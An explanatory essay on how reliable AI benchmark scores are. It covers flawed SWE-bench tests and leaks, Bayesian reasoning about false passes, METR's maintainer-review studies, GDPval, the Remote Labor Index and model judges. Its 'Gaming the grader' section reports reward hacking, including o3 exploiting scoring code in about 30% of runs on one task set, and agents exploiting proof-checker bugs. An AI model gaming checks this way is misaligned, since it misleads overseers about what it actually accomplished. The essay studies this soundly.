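
The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The audit started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was well placed to find false fails but likely to miss false passes, because a task with weak tests that models pass every time would never have been among the 138.

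If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

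The company used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see how far such leaks went. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. A passed check still shows that the code works if the model has memorized the repair, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve new tasks. Leaks also help models pass over-strict tests, because a model trained on the original repair can reproduce the arbitrary names those tests require.

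OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. Engineers saw this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put it at 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if they solved every sound one. Inadequate tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and leaks could all have contributed.

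### How much a pass should change one's confidence

Bayes' rule combines a grader's error rates with the share of work that is correct in the first place. Let $c$ be that share, $s$ the proportion of correct work that passes, and $f$ the proportion of wrong work that passes. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c + f\,(1-c)}$$

How likely a passing program is to be correct depends partly on what share of the tested programs are correct. A hypothetical test suite passes 98% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, 490 correct programs and 150 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 77% chance (490/640) of being correct. If the tasks are harder and only 200 of the 1,000 programs are correct, 196 correct programs and 240 wrong ones pass the same tests, and the chance falls to 45% (196/436).

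| Share of work that is correct | Share that passes | Chance that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 64% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5% | 33% | 15% |

The score is also most inflated when the model is weakest. It is four points too high when 80% of the work is correct and 28 points too high when 5% is. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the score. If $r$ is the share that passes, the share that is correct is $(r - f)/(s - f)$. For the third row, this gives $(0.436 - 0.30)/(0.98 - 0.30)$, or 20%.

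Cutting false passes raises confidence in a pass much more than cutting false fails does. Lowering $f$ from 30% to 3% raises the chance that a passing answer is correct from 45% to 89%, while raising $s$ from 98% to 100% hardly changes it. A proof checker's $f$ is close to zero if the formal statement correctly expresses the problem, so a pass is convincing even on a problem that almost nobody expected a model to solve.

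Repeated attempts can raise a model's score on weak tests without making each pass more reliable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of producing a correct program on each try, the tries are independent, and it stops at the first pass. With the same tests, it will pass 44% of tasks with one try and 99.7% within ten. In both cases, only 45% of the passing programs will be correct.

These rates are seldom known for real benchmarks. Audits like OpenAI's count flawed tasks, but $f$ depends on how often wrong solutions pass. To measure that, someone has to check a sample of passing solutions by another method, and human reviewers also make mistakes.

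### Gaming the grader

The calculation treats $f$ as a fixed property of the tests. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, which are mostly unrelated to the gaps in a test suite, but much less so for a system trained on automatic checks. This training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. The model gets better at the job if doing the job is the easiest way to pass, but if a shortcut passes more often or with less effort, training strengthens the shortcut, even if nobody intends it. An agent can also end up using a shortcut without further training when it has many tries and can see its score.

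*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that in METR's own tests, OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on a larger and more general set. METR thinks this is probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in many of the research tasks. The figures are from June 2025 and describe one model, so they can't be used to estimate the rate in later systems. The difference between the two sets shows that a model has no single rate, because the rate depends heavily on how much of the grader it can see.

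An agent also gains most from gaming a check when it can't solve the task honestly, which makes the Bayes problem worse on hard tasks. If only a fifth of the work is correct and gaming raises $f$ from 30% to 50%, the chance that passing work is correct drops from 45% to 33%. Measuring $f$ on programs written by people may therefore greatly underestimate it for an agent under pressure to pass. Hidden tests, a grader that the agent can't alter, and human review of suspicious runs keep $f$ down.

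*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that agents rewarded for getting past a proof checker will learn to exploit its bugs, as they have exploited weaker graders. The Collatz "disproof" shows that such a bug can exist. A solver can game the check with less effort by choosing a formal statement that is easy to prove, which is a good reason for someone else to write or read that statement.

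### A single hard success

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two central hypotheses in the theory of algorithms, using an algorithm that a Claude model had found. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$, and after decades of work nobody had lowered the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and its exponent had stayed at 3. Researchers had hypothesized that neither exponent could be lowered, and had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

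The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain is too small to matter in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm would halve the running time only once the input reached about $10^{376}$ numbers. The result is important because the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, however small.

The algorithm computes a scattered selection of entries from the product of two matrices, one tall and thin and the other short and wide. The full product is a square table with $N^2$ entries. Computing the selected entries one at a time is slow, and the known fast methods compute the whole table, which takes at least $N^2$ steps. The model started from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and kept only the operations that the selected entries need. Researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, in order to show that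 the matrix problem must be hard. The same translation turns a fast method for the matrix problem into a fast method for the other two.

Neither luck nor a polished style can explain this result. A guess can match an answer key, but a valid algorithm with a proof has too many steps to get right by guessing, and style doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof. After the two authors had finished the paper, an Anthropic model certified its main results in Lean, including the earlier results they depend on. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm that also beats the old exponent for 3SUM, so the claim that the 3SUM hypothesis is false no longer depends on one argument.

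A passed check doesn't establish how often the model succeeds. The session used 16 million output tokens, the word fragments in which models write, and the paper doesn't report how many other sessions produced nothing. Even if this was the only session, a model with a 5% success rate could have produced the result. Novaknown reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, which is some evidence against a fluke. But those results also became known because they succeeded.

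An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard, but the model developed the algorithm instead. So, unusually, nobody had selected 3SUM as a problem likely to suit AI. It may still suit AI, since the decisive step was to combine an old technique with known translations. The result might have been different for a problem that needed a new theory, or one whose solution nobody could check. We can't tell from one success how many open problems resemble 3SUM.

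How much people contributed is the hardest part to determine. The session ran without human input, so the model did more than complete someone's partial proof. But the matrix technique and the translations came from people's published work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed, so specialists could have found the idea. After Anthropic shared the algorithm with them, they simplified the presentation, replaced the model's own translation step with known ones, and extended the method to answer queries that arrive one at a time. The result supports the claim that a model, given the existing literature and a large budget, can find a proof that experts had looked for and missed. It doesn't show how often a model would do so, or how well it would do in a field with less prior work to build on.

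## The same code graded by tests and by maintainers

A test suite can pass code that is wrong, and maintainers have standards that no test covers. METR has run two studies of the combined effect of these two problems. In each, agents wrote changes to real open-source software, a test suite graded the changes, and people then judged whether they were fit to merge into the project's main code. Because both scores are for the same code, a difference between them can't come from harder tasks or a weaker model.

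### Eighteen tasks in two projects

In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*), although agents were doing well on benchmarks. To investigate this discrepancy, METR used 18 tasks from the same trial in its *Research Update*, published in August 2025. Fifteen came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average.

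An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and it passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). The model's time horizon of 59 minutes, with a slope of 1, predicts about 43% for tasks of this length, so the tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard for it.

METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks, looking for five types of failure. Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, but the reviewers judged none of the 15 fit to merge as it stood.

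| Type of failure | Changes that failed the tests | Changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. Its version passed all 26 of the original author's test cases. But the code was longer than the human version, repeated checks that the project didn't need, and didn't use an existing function that counts the characters. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

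The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes over the 15 changes. For the four that had passed the tests, it averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do such tasks from scratch. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and they leave out the time needed to find the faults. They still suggest that a good part of the work was already done in the passing changes, which neither a pass nor a rejection shows.

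Only four changes passed the tests, and even if half of all such changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The two projects are also large and mature, with stricter rules than most software. And METR put little work into getting the agent to perform at its best. Its prompt told the agent to run any formatting checks it found but didn't mention documentation, and METR thinks instructions written for each project, with good examples, might have closed some of the gap.

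### Five models and four maintainers

The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, appeared in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a change that someone proposes to a project.) This time METR recruited four active maintainers as reviewers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's flaws matter less here because its tests are only one of the two ways the changes were graded.

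METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written a change, and it mixed in 47 of the human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. A maintainer either accepted each change or requested revisions, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different solutions, but METR found no sign that they grew harsher or more lenient as they went on.

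Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failures. A valid solution had failed the tests for only one of the 27 issues involved. METR hadn't chosen these changes at random, but if the same rate held for all the failures, the maintainers' raw acceptance rate would rise by less than two percentage points.

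On average, the share of tasks on which maintainers accepted the model's change was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score. METR's headline gap is smaller, at 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), because it adjusts for how maintainers treat human work.

### The human baseline and the maintainers' reliability

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had in fact merged. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

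$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance}}{0.68}$$

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its changes on 34%, a raw gap of 26 points. These maintainers would accept only 68% of human changes that all deserved acceptance, so the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test score stays at 60% because every human change passes the tests. The adjusted gap is therefore 10 points.

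We can calculate both averages from the two published gaps. If $a$ is the average automatic score and $r$ the average raw acceptance rate, then $a - r = 34.9$ and $a - r/0.68 = 24.2$. This gives an automatic score of about 58% and a raw acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% once adjusted. Among changes that passed the tests, maintainers therefore accepted about 39% before the adjustment and 58% after it. METR describes the share they would not merge as "roughly half".

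The 68% is a reason to doubt single verdicts, since these reviewers asked for revisions to about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have risen since then, a different maintainer may have approved the change, or the same person might decide differently on another day. The study can't separate these explanations because each change went to only one reviewer. Much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, since the maintainers put the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. A single rejection of an AI-written change is therefore weak evidence that the work was inadequate, and anyone inferring low ability from low marks needs to use the average over many changes.

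Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. The second assumption favours the models. If the reviewers accepted one bad change in ten, correcting for both kinds of error would lower the estimated share of good changes among those that passed the tests from 58% to about 51%. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The true baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

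METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, so reviewers' strictness over small points matters much less here. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their automatic scores, which is good evidence that strict reviewing isn't the main cause of the gap.

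### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups: the change didn't fix the reported fault, or fixed it in a way that had bugs; it broke other parts of the program; or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the third group concerns style, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) stresses that many of the rejections concerned function.

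Stricter tests give an independent estimate of how often passing code doesn't work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tallied a strengthened test suite's results on 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%). Some of those rejections are doubtful too, because for 32 of 55 wrong changes that Shen and colleagues studied closely, the task description may not have required what the stricter test checked. METR's maintainers rejected about 61% of passing changes before the adjustment, so code that doesn't work probably explains a minority of their rejections, though the two samples cover different projects and agents.

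The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests but didn't do the job. With Claude Opus 4, the overall acceptance rate hardly moved, yet many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect that progress because it counts both as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code.

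GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model ranking differently in tests and in maintainers' reviews. It had 61 changes that passed the tests, close to the 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

### Whether the gap is widening

If test scores rise faster than maintainers' acceptance, benchmarks will exaggerate progress as well as its current level. METR fitted a straight line through each set of scores, by the model's release date, and compared the slopes. The automatic score rose faster by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% range runs from about −1 to 20, so the data are just about compatible with no widening at all. The estimate also depends heavily on which changes go into it:

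| Changes included | Average gap (points) | Widening per year (points) | Standard error of the widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

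The average gap is positive in every row, but it doesn't widen in all of them. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that didn't lead the benchmark at release, cuts the estimated widening by more than half and makes the error so large that the data would also fit a gap closing by 20 points a year. In scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers, the gap appears to shrink, although that figure is within the range of chance.

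The gap in points between the pass rate and the acceptance rate can widen without any decline in quality. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. If a new model raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises from 20% to 30%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. METR's figures look much like this. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted estimates imply that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and raw acceptance by about 12.5. Their averages were 58% and 23%, so each rose by roughly half its average per year. On these numbers, agents wrote more acceptable code each year, and the share of passing code that was acceptable stayed about the same.

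Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from the same merge rates that models had not become better programmers for over a year. It leaves out one model at a time and predicts that model's rate from the others. A flat line predicted the rates better than a rising one, with mean squared errors of 0.0100 and 0.0129, or typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. That is a small difference in a sample of five models. The method also puts sloping lines at a disadvantage in so small a sample, because predicting the first or last model means extending a line fitted to only four models. The result is a fair warning against inferring a trend from five merge rates, but five are also too few to show that there was none.

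METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. For GPT-5, the horizons are 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates are rougher than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench gives human times only in broad bands and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. The 95% range for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to be informative.

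Joel Becker, a co-author, thinks people shouldn't give such gaps too much weight. According to The Decoder, he says that if capabilities double every three to six months, a two- to tenfold gap soon closes. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months. But this assumes that the horizon under maintainers' review doubles as fast as the one under tests, and the study was too small to show that. If both do double at that rate, the tests will keep overstating the horizon by the same factor at longer task lengths.

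### One attempt, old issues and unusual conditions

The agents had one try at each task and no chance to respond to criticism. Human contributors normally revise their changes after getting comments, and the 47 human changes were the final, merged versions. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first draft is good enough, not how often an agent could produce an acceptable change after one round of comments. The 26-minute repair times from August suggest that many drafts needed little further work. METR writes that "we do not claim that this represents a fundamental capability limitation", and it expects better prompting to remove many of the remaining style problems.

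Other differences from normal reviewing bias the result in different directions. Because the issues were old, the maintainers worked without continuous-integration tools, which automatically run tests and style checks on each proposed change. METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests, but they may still have been more cautious than usual. The human changes went through the same process, so the adjustment should remove part of this effect. METR also asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. In August, all four changes that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, so requiring such tests would probably have led to many more rejections.

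The blinding was also imperfect. A maintainer might accept a human change because they remember that it is already in the project, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too wide. Maintainers might also recognise AI-written code by its style and judge it more severely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people on how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, routine changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The survey always asked about the human version first and worded the two questions differently, so it probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the maintainers' decisions would have been much harder to interpret if they had been told who wrote each change.

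These results cover only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The models' test scores on these 95 issues were close to their scores on all 500, so the tasks don't seem unusually easy or hard. There is no similar check on whether the reviewers were unusually strict or lenient. The gap in pytest is more than twice the gap in scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the cause could be the project or a strict maintainer.

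### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the leading models when the study came out, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter studies up to 16 November 2026, contains no follow-up with newer models. Two other projects study similar questions but don't settle this one.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used automatic tools in place of maintainers to assess code quality. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 of the 300 tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, the tools showed no clear difference in code quality, although Opus 4.6 typically changed three lines where Sonnet 4 changed six. One of the tools, CodeQL, showed a difference on only five of the 71 tasks, too few to detect any improvement statistically. CodeQL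 is also a poor stand-in for a maintainer, because its results favor the models' changes over the original human ones. By its measure, about half of the human changes left the code with more problems than before, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' changes.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers listed the faults that would block a merge and the lesser points that would only lower a score. Tests, scripts and language models then grade each change, and a change with any blocking fault scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Changes without blocking faults can still lose marks, so at least 51.8% of Opus 4.8's attempts on the full set must have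 been free of blocking faults. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online. METR had met the same problem in August 2025, when several of its agents found the original fix on GitHub.

These scores can't be compared with METR's because Cognition chose different tasks and made them deliberately hard. Maintainers might also disagree about whether some of the faults should block a merge. For example, one task is to add a function that prints every warning. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but a later change to the function could send the lines to different places, and the maintainer treats this as a reason to refuse the merge. Cognition gives no human baseline, so we can't tell how many changes by experienced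 contributors would have met the same standard.

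## What a judgment of open-ended work establishes

A rejection may not mean that the work was inadequate, so low marks may not show low ability. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code that their own projects had already merged. Reports, designs and videos don't even have a test suite to compare with the judges' verdict. How much a verdict shows about ability depends on what evaluators ask the judges, how often the judges agree, and how closely they examine the work.

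### Four ways to put the question

Suppose a company wants to know how well a model writes market reports. The simplest method is an absolute rating, in which a judge marks each report on a scale of, say, 1 to 5. One judge's 3 may be another's 4, so a model's average depends partly on who marked its reports. Having the same judges mark every model's reports makes the comparison fairer, but an average of 3.6 still means little outside that group of judges.

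A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. Before any model attempts the task, an expert lists what a good report should contain and gives each item a weight. The judge then decides whether the report meets each item:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the weights are 4 for the right market size, 3 for sensible recommendations, 2 for sources and 1 for layout. A report that gets only the market size wrong scores 60%, though a client who relied on it could lose a lot of money. Rubrics show where a report fell short, but they leave out whatever the expert didn't think to list.

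In a blind pairwise comparison, the judge sees two unlabelled reports, one by the model and one by a professional, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Nobody has to define a 3 or a 4. The result does depend on the professional, since beating a careless report is easy. When evaluators compare many models with one another, they often summarise the results as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two models, the predicted chance that A beats B is

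$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Evaluators can also ask whether a reasonable client would accept the report. This test is the closest to a real decision, but a report that needs ten more minutes of work gets no credit.

These methods can give conflicting results for the same models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists both rubric scores and Elo ratings for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have rubric scores of 61.8% and 61.2%, but Elo ratings of 1611 and 1800. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about three in four comparisons between them. The results conflict either because the rubric left out something important or because the comparisons rewarded something irrelevant.

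### Agreement beyond chance

Judges can agree and all be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that their verdicts track quality. Frequent disagreement does limit how well they can. The usual way to report agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, and this can be very misleading. Take two experts who each read the same 100 reports:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
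|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert A rejects | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The experts agree on 90 reports. But both reject nearly everything, so they would agree most of the time even if neither had read a word. If each accepted 10 reports at random, both would accept about 1% of the reports and both would reject about 81%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

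$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each expert had accepted half of the reports and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa also depends on how common good work is. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad reports, and judges make their mistakes independently. Kappa is 0.81 if half of the reports are good but only 0.45 if 5% are, even though the judges are equally accurate in both cases. The lower kappa is still a reason for concern because, as with weak tests, mistakes do the most damage when good work is rare. When only 5% of reports are good, half of the reports a judge accepts are bad. Requiring two votes out of three raises the share of accepted reports that are good from 50% to 88%,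 but this improvement disappears if the judges make the same mistakes, for example because they all favor confident prose.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do the work of office professions. As Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain, the benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations, which the team chose from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. One accounting task, for instance, asks for the profit and loss of a music tour. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts grade those as follows:

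1. A professional writes the request, attaches the files it needs and supplies a finished piece of work.
2. The model receives the request and the files, and produces its own version. The team runs each model three times per task.
3. Other experts in the same occupation see the request, the files and the unlabelled versions, rank them and give reasons. Three experts grade each of the model's versions.
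4. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

Some charts count only wins and others count wins plus ties, as Epoch AI notes, so published figures for the same model may differ. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and GPT-5 about 39%. In the team's later results, several models scored above 50% and the best reached roughly 74%. Newer expert-graded figures for the leading models are hard to find. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave none for GPT-6 Astra.

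A more current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, uses a language model to compare submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, practically tied with two models at 1857 and 1856. These ratings rank the models, but they don't show how often a model matches experts.

Experts in the original GDPval evaluation averaged 70.8% agreement with each other. GDPval counts a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and defines the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa, which they consider less suited to ordered scores like these, but a weighted form exists for ordered scores, and the published figure sets a ceiling on it. Graders whose verdicts were unrelated would still average at least 50% agreement under this definition, so weighted kappa can't be above $(0.708 - 0.5)/(1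 - 0.5)$, or about 0.42.

One expert's verdict on one pair is therefore unreliable, but the score averages 1,980 verdicts per model, and the choice of these 220 tasks adds a standard error of at most 3.4 percentage points. Averaging doesn't remove every effect of the graders' mistakes, because random errors pull scores towards 50%, raising the scores of weak models and lowering those of strong ones. If each pair contains one better piece of work and graders err independently, agreement of 71% implies that each grader picks the wrong one about 18% of the time. A model that was truly better on 90% of tasks would then score about 76%, and one that was better on 10% would score about 24%.

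The comparisons were also not entirely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader could often have guessed which version was AI-written and let their opinion of AI-written work affect the grade.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 whole projects that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI took from the freelance market. They include 3D models, building plans, animations, music and games. Each comes with the brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, so these are longer jobs than most of GDPval's.

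The team first tried a separate rubric for each project but gave it up because a design could satisfy every item and still not look professional. Instead, evaluators read the brief, study the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned job. They rate it as worse than the professional's work, as good, or better. If the professional's version has small flaws, evaluators must forgive similar ones in the AI's. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

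In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. If the 94.4% refers to pairs of evaluators and a simple pass or fail, the published pass rates imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of between 0.1 and 0.4. That is not clearly better than GDPval's.

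The team's audits are stronger evidence than the agreement figure. Staff rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, so few false passes can have survived. Two authors also re-judged 50 random comparisons and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, which limits wrongful rejections to 5.8% of comparisons with 95% confidence. The score was 2.5%, so the true rate could have been about 8%, but the audit rules out widespread success that strict judges wrongly rejected.

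The scores have since risen steeply:

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Human evaluators |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Human evaluators |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Human evaluators |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Human evaluators |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Not stated in the results table |
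| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Not stated in the results table |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Not stated in the results table |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Not stated in the results table |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Trained experts did the grading by hand, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2's score amounts to about 99 projects, more than 16 times as many as Manus completed 13 months earlier.

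Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project and spent $2.34 on average. By July, the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They had also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. Nobody has published results for the old models under the new conditions, so we don't know how much of the rise is due to the models. The jump from 17.9% to 41.3% between two neighbouring versions of Fable is surprising enough to raise the question of whether the set-up or the graders also changed.

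A score of 100% is also too high a standard for comparing AI with people, because a second freelancer who did the same 240 jobs would sometimes do worse than the first, and evaluators would fail those projects too.

### Language models as judges

Expert grading is expensive because it takes so long. Experts took over an hour on average to grade one GDPval comparison, so the nine comparisons for each task and model took more than nine hours, longer than the roughly seven hours a professional needs to do the task. A language model can compare the same files in minutes and repeat this for every new release, which is why many evaluators now use one.

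The judge's instructions resemble those for human graders. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, prints the prompt for a GDPval-AA judge. The judge must examine each submission separately before comparing them, consider correctness, completeness and usability, and cite specific evidence for each decisive difference. It may not guess which system wrote a submission or favour one because of its position. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much useful work AI systems produce per unit of energy, gives its judge the task's rubric as well and balances the order in which submissions appear.

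These precautions address known faults. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Showing each system first equally often removes the overall advantage of a position, though individual verdicts remain noisy. Length also affects verdicts. Yann Dubois and colleagues found in 2024 that on one popular benchmark, a model's win rate went from about 23% when it was asked to be brief to about 64% when it was asked to be wordy. Newer judges may do better, but telling a model to ignore length or position doesn't guarantee that it will.

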